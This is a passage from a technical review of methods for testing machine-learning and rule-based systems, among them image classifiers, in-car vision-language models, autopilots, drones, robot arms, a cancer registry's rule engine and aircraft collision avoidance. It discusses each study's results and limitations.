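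The main search mixes the code for one class with the code for a rival class and looks for the smallest change that makes the classifier predict a different class. The resulting images lie between two classes by design, so some will be ambiguous to people too. Two annotators judged whether each image was still a valid example of its original class, a single question that covers both validity and the label. The table shows how many of 25 misclassified images the annotators accepted, with the number of starting codes the search used in brackets. The adaptive version lowers $\psi$ separately for each starting code, only as far as needed to get an acceptable starting image.

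| Images | No truncation | $\psi = 0.6$ | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 11 (504) | 20 (455) | 15 (161) |
| Clothing (Fashion-MNIST) | 23 (431) | 24 (392) | 22 (169) |
| CIFAR-10 | 13 (275) | 17 (158) | 13 (255) |

With 25 images per setting, only the improvement from 11 to 20 on handwritten digits is hard to attribute to chance. The adaptive version needed the fewest starting codes for digits, about 11 per accepted failure, compared with 46 without truncation. On CIFAR-10 it needed about 20, while a fixed $\psi$ of 0.6 needed nine, so the best setting seems to depend on the images.

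Merabishvili and colleagues also tried truncation without mixing, lowering $\psi$ until the classifier changed its answer. For clothing, this produced 25 accepted failures from only 93 starting codes. In one example, people rejected the initial image, which the classifier labelled as expected. At $\psi = 0.55$, people could recognise the image, but the classifier got it wrong.

### Describing the inside of a car

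Scene parameters let testers ask more detailed questions than "which digit is this?" *Search-based Testing of Vision Language Models for In-Car Scene Understanding* (Sorokin and Friedl, 2026) presents ISU-Test, which tests vision-language models that describe a car's interior from a camera image. The tool sets features such as the driver's build and expression, the seat belt, the position of a phone, the direction of a child seat and the lighting, then renders the scene. Explicit rules exclude impossible scenes, such as those with luggage and a child in the same place.

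The model under test answers 12 multiple-choice questions about the picture. Eight questions, including those about the seat belt and the child, are worth 0.1 each. The other four, including those about the driver's gender and expression, are worth 0.05 each. An evolutionary search tries to lower the total score while favouring scenes that differ from earlier ones. In the strict version of the test, any wrong answer counts as a failure. A looser version sets the threshold at 0.8, the score after two wrong answers worth 0.1 each.

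| Model | Strict: search | Strict: random | Looser: search | Looser: random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Chat | 88.2% | 71.7% | 10.5% | 1.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 60.0% | 38.2% | 15.2% | 1.5% |
| BMW prototype | 66.5% | 37.2% | 20.8% | 5.7% |
| BMW prototype, lighter version | 61.7% | 30.0% | 14.2% | 2.3% |

Sorokin and Friedl report that search found up to ten times as many failures as random testing. That figure is for Gemini under the looser threshold, and under the strict one the ratio is about 1.6. A fifth model, the small MoonDream2, failed on every scene under both thresholds, so search could not find more failures than random testing. GPT-5-Chat most often mistook a happy driver for a serious one, while Gemini and the BMW prototypes most often got the direction of the baby seat wrong, which could affect safety. All these models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

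The team recreated 53 scenes in a real car, with three volunteers and a doll for the baby, to check whether the rendered images were a fair test. Three independent annotators agreed that every real scene matched its rendered version. The lighter BMW prototype was then run on both versions, and for 89 per cent of the features its output was either correct on both or incorrect on both.

The 89 per cent agreement is not the share of failures that were real, because the sample included scenes that had passed and many of the matching answers were correct both times. With 12 answers per scene, 11 per cent disagreement means that about 1.3 answers per scene differed on average, and under the strict rule one answer can decide the verdict. The differences were concentrated in a few features, such as luggage behind the front seats and a black belt on a black shirt, so failures involving those features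 most need a check in a real car.

Sorokin and Friedl also tried to make the pictures more realistic. Copying the visual style of a real photograph raised the agreement by 2.6 per cent. More powerful image generators made better-looking pictures but sometimes moved the driver's arms or the camera, so those pictures no longer matched the recorded answers.

### Turning written requirements into images

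Neither a simulator nor a starting image is necessary if a tester can describe the desired picture in words. Mozumder, Toledo and colleagues (2025), in *RBT4DNN*, start from requirements with an "if" part and a "shall" part. For example, if a vehicle is within ten metres in the same lane ahead, the driving network shall not accelerate. The method has three steps:

1. Label the training images with the terms that appear in the requirements, such as "in the same lane".
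2. Select the images that match the "if" part and use them to fine-tune an image generator called Flux.
3. Generate new images from the "if" part, run the system on them and check its output against the "shall" part.

The fine-tuning matters because without it Flux sometimes drew cars driving the wrong way or moved the camera. Fine-tuning took about an hour per requirement on one graphics processor.

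Mozumder and colleagues tested networks that recognise digits, detect glasses on faces or drive a simulated car against 19 requirements. Automatic classifiers judged that 91.9 per cent of the images matched the "if" part of the relevant requirement. The tests exposed failures for 17 requirements. Some were plain errors, such as failing to detect glasses that a person was clearly wearing.

Mozumder and colleagues report false-positive rates below 11.5 per cent, but these are shares of all tests, not of failures. The difference is large for the requirement to accelerate at a green light if no vehicle is within ten metres ahead. About 11.3 per cent of those tests failed. People inspected 30 of the failures, and all showed a car that was too close, so the network was right not to accelerate. The estimated false-positive rate was therefore also 11.3 per cent, although none of the inspected failures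 was real. Mozumder and colleagues then removed training images with a car 16 to 25 metres ahead and fine-tuned the generator again. Only one of 1,000 new tests failed, and its image didn't meet the requirement's condition either.

Another requirement was that the car shall slow down if a red or yellow light controls its lane. The network violated this very often, but the red light in the inspected images was far down the road. The images were valid, and the requirement was too broad. Mozumder and colleagues suggest adding a distance to it, such as 25 metres.

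### Making simulated streets look real

DESIGNATE, a tool by Attaoui and colleagues, combines a simulator's reliable labels with the realism of a GAN. It searches over the position and direction of a car in a simulated town. For each view, the simulator produces a map that labels every pixel as road, car, building and so on. A GAN trained on photographs of European cities turns the map into a realistic street scene, and the map also serves as the correct answer for that scene.

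The system under test is a network that labels every pixel. Its score compares the pixels it marks as car with the true ones:

$$\text{overlap} = \frac{\text{car pixels found}}{\text{car pixels found} + \text{car pixels missed} + \text{pixels wrongly marked as car}}$$

If the cars cover 1,000 pixels and the network finds 800 of them but also marks 100 others, the overlap is 800/1,100, or 0.73.

The search discards views in which there are no cars or cars fill 40 per cent or more of the picture. It must also detect when the GAN leaves out a car. The network under test usually does better on the realistic picture than on the simulator's own, so if it does worse by more than 0.1, DESIGNATE treats this as a GAN error and discards the picture. This check takes little compute, but it can discard a real failure in which the GAN drew the car properly and the network missed it.

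Attaoui and colleagues also tested a network that recognises rocks and sand on Mars, using a much cruder simulator. These are the median overlaps, averaged over all the types of ground for Mars:

| Test images | City | Mars |
|---|---|---|
| Search with GAN pictures | 0.77 | 0.49 |
| Search with simulator pictures only | 0.84 | 0.32 |
| Random views with GAN pictures | 0.85 | 0.64 |

In the city, a quarter of the pictures from the full method led the network to miss every car pixel. On Mars, the network's accuracy was lower when the search ran without the GAN. Attaoui and colleagues attribute this to the crude simulator, whose unrealistic pictures confuse the network in ways that real ones would not. That is plausible, but it means they treat low accuracy as a success in the city and as a sign of invalid images on Mars, so accuracy alone can't show which method finds more real failures.

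Retraining on the generated images raised the network's accuracy by eight percentage points, a larger gain than the competing methods achieved. The gain is good evidence that the images contained something useful to learn, but it doesn't show that the original failures are gone. Retraining can also introduce new failures, so the tester has to search again with the new network. Invalid images can do harm during retraining. If the GAN leaves out a car that the map still marks, the network learns to detect a car on an empty road.

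### From a misread image to a wrong action

A network's mistake on a valid image may not affect what the machine does. Attaoui and colleagues inspected the failures that DeepJanus found in the simulated town, and most involved distant cars that covered only a few pixels. Such cars are unlikely to affect how the vehicle drives. Yet if a distant car is the only one in the image, missing it gives an overlap of zero, the same as missing a car directly ahead.

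The timing of errors matters as well. Suppose a car's camera takes 20 pictures a second and the network misses a pedestrian in 1 per cent of them. If the misses are evenly spread, there is one every five seconds, and software that combines several pictures can easily bridge the gap. But the misses could also come as 20 in a row every 100 seconds. The car would then miss the pedestrian for a full second, while travelling about 14 metres at 50 km/h. Tests on separate images give the same error rate in both cases. The second pattern is plausible because consecutive pictures look alike and tend to cause the same mistake.

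Small errors can also build up. Suppose a network misjudges a car's direction by half a degree, and a single-image test allows errors of up to one degree, so every image passes. At 50 km/h, the car drifts sideways by about 12 centimetres a second, or about a metre in eight seconds. Often the next images will show that the car is off-centre, and the network will steer it back. But if the training images all came from the middle of the lane, the off-centre view may be unfamiliar, and the error may grow.

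Only a closed-loop test, in which the system's actions change what it senses next, can distinguish these outcomes. Such a test takes much longer than classifying one picture, and a crash doesn't by itself show that perception was at fault. Scene parameters suit these tests because the simulator can render the next view from wherever the car has moved. The pixel and latent-code searches above each produce a single picture, which doesn't determine what the camera would see a moment later.

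## Robotic systems: driving, flight and manipulation

A closed-loop test begins with a scene, such as the position and speed of every vehicle at a junction. The simulator computes what the machine's sensors would detect, the software under test chooses an action, and the simulator advances the scene by a fraction of a second. This cycle repeats until the machine finishes its task, fails or runs out of time. The oracle then checks the recorded run.

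In most of the tests below, the tester chooses the starting scene and changes nothing afterwards. Many randomly generated scenes would be useless, because two objects overlap or because no driver or robot could cope with them, so test generators need rules about which scenes to allow. If the rules are too loose, the tests produce failures that nobody could have prevented, but tightening them too far excludes scenes that would reveal real failures.

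### Driving

Searches over roads test whether a car can stay in its lane, usually without other traffic. The test input is a list of points, and the generator builds a road along a smooth curve through them. The search moves the points to bring the car closer to the edge of its lane.

The generator rejects roads that cross themselves or bend too sharply. The limit on sharpness depends on what the software controls. If the tyres can provide a sideways acceleration of 7 metres per second squared, the tightest bend a car can take at 50 km/h has a radius of about 28 metres. A bend with a 20-metre radius would be an unfair test for software that only steers while the speed stays fixed at 50 km/h, but a fair one for software that can also brake, because the car could take the bend at about 42 km/h.

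Tests with other road users have a similar problem, since a search that controls another car can make it ram the car under test. Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2024), in *Rigorous Simulation-based Testing for Autonomous Driving Systems*, avoid this by calculating which starting positions and speeds leave the car under test at least one safe course of action. They divide driving into following a road, merging into a road where others have priority, and crossing a junction. The critical tests need only three vehicles: the car under test, an arriving vehicle whose route may cross that car's, and a vehicle ahead on the far side of the crossing.

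The hardest tests give the car only just enough room to go. In an invented example, a car approaches a junction at 10 metres per second and can brake at 5 metres per second squared. It needs 10 metres to stop, so it has to decide at least 10 metres before the junction. To get across, it must cover those 10 metres, the 8 metres of the junction and its own length of 5 metres, which takes 1.9 seconds if it accelerates at 2 metres per second squared. A car arriving from the side at 15 metres per second covers 29 metres in that time. The car under test can cross if the arriving car is more than 29 metres away, and should wait if it is closer. Once across, it will be moving at nearly 14 metres per second, so it also needs another 19 metres of free road to stop behind a queue.

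A tester would place the arriving car slightly closer than 29 metres in one test and slightly further away in another. If the car under test pulls out in the first test and causes a collision, its software is at fault, because the car had room to stop.

Li and colleagues used such tests on four open-source autopilots: Apollo, Autoware, and those of the Carla and LGSVL simulators. They found accidents, software failures and breaches of traffic rules. Most accidents happened when the autopilot switched from approaching cautiously to crossing, because it overestimated what the car could do. Some autopilots were also so cautious that they would hold up traffic. They argue that random tests would rarely expose these defects, because the positions and speeds have to match so closely.

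They also argue that a car that passes the hardest tests will pass the easier ones, which would greatly reduce the number of tests. This assumes the autopilot behaves rationally, so that if it correctly judges a gap of 30 metres, it can also judge one of 60. The assumption is more plausible for their method, which gives the autopilot the positions and speeds of nearby vehicles, than for a system that must detect them in camera images. Such a system might miss an arriving car at 60 metres because the car is smaller in the image.

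Their results date from 2024, but researchers were still finding collisions in Apollo in 2026, including the 658 that DeFT replayed.

Another difficulty is deciding which of many existing tests to run again after the software changes. *ICST Tool Competition 2025* (Birchler, Klikovits and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest that compared five tools with a baseline on this task for self-driving cars. There are more detailed recent results for tools that generate new tests for drones.

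### Drones

Since 2024, software-testing conferences have run a competition for tools that generate drone tests. The tools test PX4-Avoidance, which uses the drone's cameras to steer it around obstacles. Each tool receives a fixed flight route and places boxes in a 70-by-40-metre area, without letting them overlap or extend beyond it. The simulator stops any flight after 500 seconds. The organisers run each scored test three times and average the results.

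A test counts as a hit if the drone comes within 1.5 metres of a box, so most hits may be near misses rather than collisions. A hit earns one point, or two if the distance is under a metre and five if it is under 25 centimetres. The score is these points divided by the flight time and by the square of the number of boxes. With the same points and flight time, a test with two boxes scores a quarter as much as a test with one, which penalises tools that simply surround the drone with boxes.

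*Symmetry-Aware Surrogate-Assisted Testing of UAVs* presents a method based on the idea that a drone should react to a box the same way whichever compass direction it flies. The researchers simulated 2,716 flights along one straight route, each with two boxes, and trained a small neural network to predict how close the drone would come to a box. To test a new route, the method picks the straight section with the most room around it. It then shifts and rotates that section to match the training route, so the same network can make predictions for it.

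The search first collects the tests with the smallest predicted distances. It then replaces some of them with tests that make the boxes more varied, as long as the predicted distance stays below 1.5 metres. Only the final list goes to the simulator. These are the results for three competition routes:

| Route | Times the route crosses the obstacle area | Typical prediction error | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|
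| Mission 2 | 2 | 1.35 m | 34% |
| Mission 4 | 1 | 0.71 m | 49% |
| Mission 5 | 3 | 1.46 m | 42% |

On new tests along the training route, the typical error was 0.50 metres. The predictions were worse for missions 2 and 5, probably because these missions cross the obstacle area more than once and the network learned from flights that crossed it only once. An error of 1.4 metres is almost as large as the threshold for a hit. Mission 5 had a higher hit rate than mission 2 despite its larger error, but three routes are too few to show how error and hit rate are related.

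The overall hit rate was 42 per cent (375 hits in 900 simulations), compared with 10 per cent for the training flights. This comparison is only rough, because the training flights all used the straight route and random boxes on the three missions might have a different hit rate. The hit rate was 49 per cent when the method simulated 100 tests per mission and 38 per cent when it simulated 200, because a longer list has to include less promising tests.

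The researchers recalculated the scores of earlier competition entries and compared them with their own. Their method came first under the 2024 and 2025 rules and second under the 2026 rules, which give half the weight to near misses and a quarter each to the variety of the obstacles and of the flight paths. The table shows the 2026 comparison, with ranges across the three missions:

| Tool | Near misses among scored tests | Variety of obstacles | Variety of flight paths |
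|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligent-UAV-Gen (first) | 43 of 56 | 6.9–10.7 | 3.1–4.1 |
| Symmetry-aware surrogate | 58 of 60 | 16.9–39.1 | 1.4–2.7 |
| TLQD | 21 of 60 | 4.7–16.7 | 14.4–39.6 |
| Surrealist | 21 of 53 | 2.7–3.0 | 1.0–4.3 |

The 58 near misses out of 60 show that near misses happened again when the drone flew the same tests, which is useful because simulators can give different results for the same test. They don't show that the network's predictions were 97 per cent accurate, because the method had already simulated these tests and submitted the ones with the best scores.

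The surrogate method had the most varied obstacles on every mission, but its flight paths were among the least varied. Many of its scenes look different but make the drone fly in much the same way, so they may expose the same weakness. The researchers suggest that their boxes were too small and too restricted in position to push the drone onto very different paths. TLQD had by far the most varied flights, but only about a third of its scored tests were near misses.

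### Robot arms

For a robot arm, the test input is usually an arrangement of objects on a table or conveyor belt. *VLATest* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) describes an early test generator for vision-language-action models. It varies ten properties of a scene: the type, position and orientation of the objects named in the task, the same three properties of other objects, the number of other objects, the brightness of the light, and the camera's position and angle.

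Wang and colleagues kept the objects at least 15 centimetres apart and listed combinations that no robot could manage, such as balancing an apple on a ball. They limited the camera's movement so that the whole scene stayed in view, and checked that people could still recognise the images under the strongest and weakest light. A run took about 20 seconds, and the full study took 586 hours on graphics processors.

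VLATest chooses scenes at random rather than searching for failures. Seven models released between 2022 and 2024 each attempted 1,000 scenes per task. On average, they succeeded at picking up an object in 12.8 per cent of scenes, and the best model succeeded in 34.4 per cent. For putting one object inside another, the average was 0.5 per cent. Adding four other objects to the scene lowered the average success rate for picking up an object from 17.3 to 8.3 per cent.

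Wang and colleagues then repeated the 1,434 successful runs with different lighting or a slightly different camera position. The success rate was 61 per cent with different lighting, but only 34 per cent with a different camera position. The effect of lighting depended heavily on the task. Under different lighting, more than half of the pick-up runs failed, compared with only about 5 per cent of those in which the robot had to move one object near another. Because only successful runs were repeated, the comparison would overstate these effects for any model whose results vary between runs. Some of that model's repeated runs would have failed without any change.

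These success rates are now out of date. FATE-VLA, the surrogate search described earlier, tested the newer GR00T-N1.6 on the same kind of pick-up task in random scenes, and the model succeeded in about 64 per cent of them. The difference probably reflects better models more than easier scenes, because OpenVLA succeeded in 5.9 per cent of scenes in VLATest and about 5 per cent in FATE-VLA.

#### Searching for vision errors

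In industrial robots, a separate neural network often finds the objects, and conventional software then moves the arm. In *In-Simulation Testing of Deep Learning Vision Models in Autonomous Robotic Manipulators*, Humeniuk, Ben Braiek and colleagues (2024) present MARTENS, a tool for testing such systems. They tested two robots that take three cardboard boxes from a conveyor belt and place them on a pallet. One lifts the boxes by suction, and the other uses a two-fingered gripper.

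Each test input sets the position and rotation of each box and the brightness of the light, ten numbers in all. The boxes must not overlap and must be visible to the camera. A run fails if a box ends up more than 5 degrees from the correct angle or more than half its own size from its target. A run took 280 seconds on average for the suction robot and 310 for the gripper, so all the searches together would take about 15 days on one machine.

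The evolutionary search tries to increase the vision network's errors. Its score is

$$0.5\,\frac{e_{\text{position}}}{1\text{ cm}} + 0.5\,\frac{e_{\text{angle}}}{1^\circ}$$

where the two errors are the largest for any of the three boxes. For example, misjudging a position by 2 centimetres and an angle by 4 degrees gives a score of 3.

Humeniuk and colleagues ran the evolutionary and random searches five times each, with 220 tests per search:

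| Robot | Search | Failures | Failures despite accurate vision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suction | Random | 532 of 1,093 | 22 |
| Suction | Evolutionary | 794 of 1,082 | 12 |
| Gripper | Random | 27 of 1,100 | 18 |
| Gripper | Evolutionary | 34 of 1,084 | 22 |

Evolutionary and random search together found 1,326 failures for the suction robot and 61 for the gripper. Evolutionary search found about 50 per cent more failures than random search for the suction robot and 26 per cent more for the gripper. The gripper difference is only seven failures and could easily be due to chance.

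For the suction robot, the evolutionary search found fewer of the failures that occurred despite accurate vision, as expected given that its score rewards only vision errors. About two-thirds of the gripper's failures were of this kind, so a score based on each box's final distance from its target might have suited the gripper better.

Humeniuk and colleagues retrained the vision networks on images from the failures and near failures, then repeated those tests. Only four of about 1,600 failed. Because the networks had learned from images of the same scenes, the result doesn't show how they would perform in new ones. Better vision could not have prevented the remaining failures. In some, the arm shook before it put the box down. In others, the boxes were too close together for the gripper to fit between them.

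The second kind is a real defect only if boxes sometimes arrive that close together at the factory. In that case, the engineers have to change the equipment, and they suggested speeding up part of the conveyor to spread the boxes out. Otherwise, the generator should have excluded the scene.

#### Injecting faults

Testers can also disturb a robot during a run. *EAST* (Tian, Li and colleagues, 2026) does this in a digital twin, a simulation that mirrors a particular physical system. It uses eight kinds of fault, including hiding the target from the camera, swapping two objects in the instruction, changing an object's friction, delaying one arm's movements, and making one hand release an object before the other is ready to take it.

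The experiments covered two robot-control models and six tasks. Some faults apply only to certain combinations of model and task. For example, one model receives no written instructions, so a fault that swaps instructions can't be applied to it. This leaves 74 possible combinations of task, model and fault. After each run, EAST checks whether the fault took effect and whether it exposed the robot to the intended hazard. It then evaluates safety and task success separately.

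Tian and colleagues gave each method 600 tests and repeated the comparison with five sets of random seeds. A test is valid if the records show that the fault occurred and contain enough information to judge the outcome.

| Method | Safety failures among valid tests | Combinations with a valid test, out of 74 | Distinct kinds of safety failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAST | 35.3% | 63 | 27 |
| Random choice of permitted faults | 36.1% | 53–59 | 39 |
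| First rule that applies | 41.3% | 12 | 8 |

EAST chooses all its tests in advance, so it can't use earlier results to pick better ones and is unlikely to have a higher hit rate than random choice. Its advantage is that it tries every combination. Random choice missed some but still found more kinds of failure.

In 82 of EAST's valid tests, the robot completed the task but broke a safety rule along the way. One of these tests changed the instruction from "place the container on the plate" to "place the plate on the container". The robot first released the container in the wrong place, then finished the original task. An oracle that checked only the final positions would have passed this run. However, the success check was still based on the original instruction, so the run counted as a success even though the robot had not done what it was told.

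Tian and colleagues also ran 600 tests without any fault and counted no safety failures. This doesn't prove that the faults caused the failures in the other runs, because their definition counts a run as a safety failure only if it exposes the robot to the intended hazard. A run without a fault can't meet that definition, whatever the robot does. In a separate experiment with 200 runs per fault, they counted 67 or 68 safety failures for each of five quite different faults. The robots may often break the same rules in certain tasks with or without the fault, which could explain the similar counts. Counting every broken rule in the fault-free runs would test this.

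### From simulation to real machines

Tests on real robots are much less common in research than tests in simulation. In their review of robot testing, Chur and colleagues classed 43 papers as mainly about simulation-based testing and 13 as mainly about real-world testing.

An easy partial check is to show a vision network real photographs of the same kind of scene. Humeniuk and colleagues took about 100 photographs at each of the two robot installations and measured how well the networks located the boxes, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Networks trained only on simulated images scored 0.98 in simulation, but on photographs they scored 0.91 for the suction robot and 0.72 for the gripper. Retraining on the simulated failures raised the photograph scores to 0.92 and 0.82. The engineers attributed much of the remaining gap for the gripper to the real camera's lens, which distorted the edges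 of its taller, narrower boxes. Giving the simulated camera the same distortion could correct for this. The check doesn't test whether the real arm would drop or misplace a box.

*Generalizable Robustness Testing of DNN-Based Robotic Navigation Systems via XAI-Guided Search* (Sohail, Illaramendi and Arrieta, 2026) repeated simulated tests on a real machine, a small wheeled rover whose neural network steers it along a track marked with coloured tape. Each test places up to ten small circles of noise on the camera images, covering less than a tenth of the picture. A test fails if the rover leaves the track.

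The search applies the same circles to 51 representative images, without running the rover, and looks for patterns that change the steering as much as possible while altering as few pixels as possible. It places the circles using an explanation method that estimates how strongly each pixel influences the steering. This method requires access to the network's internals, so the search is not black-box.

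Sohail and colleagues then ran the resulting patterns in a closed-loop simulation. In a typical guided search, 70 per cent of the patterns made the rover leave the track, compared with 54 per cent in a search without this guidance. The guided search took about 1.6 times as long for the same number of steps, so part of its advantage might disappear if both searches had equal time. The other 30 per cent of the guided patterns were also chosen for their effect on steering, but they did not cause a failure because the rover could recover from the errors.

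For the comparison with reality, Sohail and colleagues picked 30 patterns that had caused a failure in simulation and 30 that had not. They ran each pattern once on the real rover and compared the result with two simulated runs, which gives 120 comparisons:

| | Real rover left the track | Real rover stayed on the track |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated run failed | 58 | 3 |
| Simulated run passed | 28 | 31 |

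The simulation and the real rover agreed in 74 per cent of the comparisons. The real rover also failed in 95 per cent of the cases where the simulated one did. Simulated passes were much less reliable, because the real rover left the track in 47 per cent of those cases. That figure comes from only about 30 different patterns, so the true share could be from about 28 to 66 per cent.

Sohail and colleagues also report that the simulation detected 67 per cent of the real failures, but this figure depends on their having picked equal numbers of simulated passes and failures. If 70 per cent of the patterns had failed in simulation, with the 95 and 47 per cent rates unchanged, the simulation would have detected about 82 per cent of the real failures. If only 10 per cent had failed, it would have detected about 18 per cent. The 95 and 47 per cent rates are therefore a better starting point for applying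 the results to another set of tests.

The shape of the real track, rather than errors in the simulator, may explain some of the missed failures. The simulated track was a large oval, while the real one was U-shaped with tighter bends, which left the rover less room to recover. Sohail and colleagues chose different tracks to see whether the noise patterns would work on both, so the experiment can't separate errors in the simulator from the greater difficulty of the real track. Repeating it with the same track in both settings would separate the two.

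A simulator that makes dangerous scenes look safe leads a search away from them, as a lenient oracle does. Repeating only the simulated failures on the real machine won't reveal these scenes, so some physical tests should repeat a random sample of the simulated passes. Even if 30 such tests all passed, up to about 10 per cent of the simulated passes could still be failures on the real machine.

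## Rule-based systems: medical rules, collision avoidance and flight planning

A rule-based system follows explicit instructions, so an expert can read each rule and judge whether it is right, which nobody can do with a neural network's weights. But two sensible rules can give a bad result together, and people who edit one rule may not notice its effect on another. Rules also have to handle inputs that their writers did not foresee. For example, one rule at the Cancer Registry of Norway fills in a field with "yes" for 17 diagnostic codes and "no" for 13 others, and leaves it empty for any other code, but reading the rule doesn't show whether another code will ever arrive.

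A search for failures in such a system has less to guide it than a search over road shapes or lighting. Many fields in a medical record hold codes, and surgery code 95 may be unrelated to code 96, so a record with code 95 may be no closer to triggering a rule about code 96 than a record with code 12. If a rule applies to one of 20 message types and one of 100 surgery codes, a generator that picks both at random will trigger it on average once in 2,000 records. However, the rules form a finite list, so the tester can count how many the tests have exercised.

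### Medical rules at the Cancer Registry of Norway

The registry receives patient data from hospitals and laboratories as *cancer messages*, each with 51 medical variables. Its rule engine, GURI, checks the messages with *validation rules* and combines them into patient histories with *aggregation rules*. Medical staff edit the rules through a graphical interface. The number of validation rules rose from 30 in December 2017 to 70 in January 2022, while GURI's code hardly changed. The registry tested GURI mainly by hand until Laaber, Yue and colleagues (2023), in *Automated Test Generation for Medical Rules Web Services*, tried automated tools on ten versions of the rules.

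One validation rule concerns messages of type H. If the surgery code is 96, the basis code must be greater than 32:

$$\text{type} = H \;\Rightarrow\; (\text{surgery} = 96 \;\Rightarrow\; \text{basis} > 32)$$

GURI returns a result for every rule. These are the results that four messages should get from this one:

| Type | Surgery | Basis | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not H | 96 | 20 | Not Applied |
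| H | 12 | 20 | Pass |
| H | 96 | 40 | Pass |
| H | 96 | 20 | Fail |

GURI can also return a Warning for data that is possible but doubtful, such as a patient aged 120. A Fail means that GURI rejected the message, as it should when the data is bad, so it is not a failure of GURI itself. The second message passes without testing the limit on the basis code.

#### How EvoMaster and EvoGURI work

EvoMaster is an open-source tool that tests programs through their web interfaces. Its black-box version reads a description of the interface, fills in the fields of a request at random and sends it. It keeps the request as a test if the response has a status code, such as success or server error, that it has not yet seen from that part of the interface. The white-box version uses evolutionary search to find requests that run more of the program's code.

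In the 2023 study, each tool ran for an hour on each version of the rules, with 30 repetitions. The black-box tool triggered all the aggregation rules but only 12.86 per cent of the validation rules in one version and 25.81 per cent at best, or about eight or nine rules in each case. White-box access didn't help because GURI keeps its rules in a database, so triggering another rule doesn't necessarily run more lines of code, which is what the white-box search rewards.

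In *Testing Medical Rules Web Services in Practice*, Laaber, Ali and colleagues (2024) added the permitted values of each medical variable to the interface description, because most of the tools' requests had contained impossible values. They also built EvoGURI, which extends the black-box version to read the result of every rule from GURI's response. EvoGURI keeps a request if it produces a new result for any rule. For the type H rule, it would keep the first message that passes and the first that fails.

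To measure whether the tests could detect mistakes, Laaber and colleagues made 2,279 faulty copies of the latest rules, each with one small change, such as "and" in place of "or". The table shows how many validation rules gave each result, out of an average of 54 across the ten versions. It also shows the share of faulty copies that the saved tests detected. The three white-box versions use different evolutionary algorithms.

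| Tool | Rules with a Pass | Rules with a Fail | Tests saved | Faulty validation rules detected | Faulty aggregation rules detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EvoGURI | 31.4 | 37.9 | 43 | 96% | 100% |
| EvoMaster black-box | 31.4 | 38.1 | 10 | 0% | 0% |
| EvoMaster white-box, MIO | 11.2 | 18.0 | 34 | 13% | 100% |
| EvoMaster white-box, MOSA | 16.5 | 26.2 | 48 | 96% | 100% |
| EvoMaster white-box, WTS | 22.8 | 30.9 | 50 | 96% | 100% |

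The better interface description made the larger difference to rule coverage. Without it, EvoGURI got a Pass from only about four validation rules and a Fail from about five. Counting rule results helped EvoGURI decide which requests to save, but didn't help it trigger more rules than the ordinary black-box version, since both generate requests at random. The ordinary version triggered the same rules but discarded most of those requests because they returned no new status codes.

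The detection rates are less impressive than they look because most of the faults were easy to detect, as Laaber and colleagues acknowledge. None of their changes altered a numerical limit or replaced "greater than" with "at least". If someone typed "at least 32" instead of "greater than 32" in the type H rule, only a message with a basis code of exactly 32 would reveal the mistake. EvoGURI might not save that message if it already has a Pass and a Fail for the rule. The detection rates also come from a single set of tests per tool.

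#### What the tests could judge

The tools found a few real errors in GURI, mostly crashes caused by badly formed dates, and one error in how it reads rules. Crashes are easy to recognise, but it is much harder to tell whether a rule should have accepted a randomly generated patient, and Laaber and colleagues had no oracle for that. They suggest comparing GURI with a second implementation of the same medical standards, using metamorphic relations, or asking a language model. Another option is to save the current results and compare them with the next version's. This would catch accidental changes, but it would treat any mistake in the current rules as correct, and someone would have to review every result that changed on purpose.

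The generated messages also differ greatly from real ones. Validation rules return a Fail in about 0.05 per cent of cases in the registry's daily work, compared with 5.27 per cent in EvoGURI's tests of the latest rules. The higher failure rate is useful for testing how GURI rejects bad data. But a message with permitted values in every field can still describe an unrealistic patient, so the tests can't show how often a faulty rule would affect real records.

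### Aircraft collision avoidance

Large passenger and cargo aircraft carry a system that warns pilots of a possible collision and tells them to climb, descend or hold their vertical speed. The older system, TCAS, has been in service since 1993 and follows logic that engineers wrote by hand. Its successor, ACAS X, looks up its advice in a large table. To build the table, the designers wrote a probabilistic model of how aircraft encounters develop, and an algorithm computed the best advice for each situation in advance. An engineer can look up any single entry, but no one can predict from the table how an encounter between two moving aircraft will develop over a long series of entries.

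The pilots' reaction time is a large part of the problem. In the simulations below, a pilot responds to the first instruction after five seconds and to later ones after three. If an aircraft in level flight is first instructed to climb at 1,500 feet per minute (25 feet per second), the pilot waits five seconds, then accelerates upwards at 0.25 g and reaches that climb rate about three seconds later. The aircraft has gained 100 feet about 10.5 seconds after the instruction. An aircraft descending at 70 feet per second when it gets the instruction loses about 650 feet before it can level off.

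#### Stress tests with two and three aircraft

In *Adaptive Stress Testing of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems*, Lee, Kochenderfer and colleagues tested an early prototype of ACAS X in 2015. They defined a failure as a near mid-air collision, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically. The adversary controlled what the pilots did when they weren't following an instruction. In tests with two aircraft, the starting positions and the likelihood of each manoeuvre came from a statistical model of US air traffic fitted to radar data. In tests with three, the aircraft started on a circle and flew towards its centre, where they would meet after 40 seconds if nobody reacted.

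The search used the straight-line distance at closest approach to measure how near a run came to failing. This is simpler than the separation formula given earlier, but it doesn't always rank runs correctly. For example, a run in which two aircraft pass 450 feet apart horizontally and 50 feet apart vertically, a distance of about 453 feet, counts as a failure, but a run in which one aircraft passes 150 feet directly above the other does not.

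The search found a near collision in 18 per cent of the two-aircraft encounters, with 2,000 iterations for each starting situation, and in 25 per cent of the three-aircraft encounters, with 1,000 iterations. The testers chose starting situations that were likely to lead to trouble, so these figures are not accident rates. When the search found nothing, it could mean that no near collision was possible from that start or that the search was too short. In a separate set of 1.5 million simulated encounters without an adversary, ACAS X reduced the risk of a near collision to 0.28 per cent of what it would be with no system, compared with 0.8 per cent for TCAS.

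Most failures with two aircraft had several causes. In one, the aircraft crossed in altitude before a pilot had reacted to an instruction to climb, so the pilot climbed towards the other aircraft. ACAS X reversed its instruction, but the second reaction delay left too little time. In other cases, an aircraft turned sharply, accelerated suddenly towards the other, or first moved in the opposite direction to the instruction. The simulation probably exaggerates the sudden manoeuvres, because its pilots did not react to the earlier warning of nearby traffic that real pilots get.

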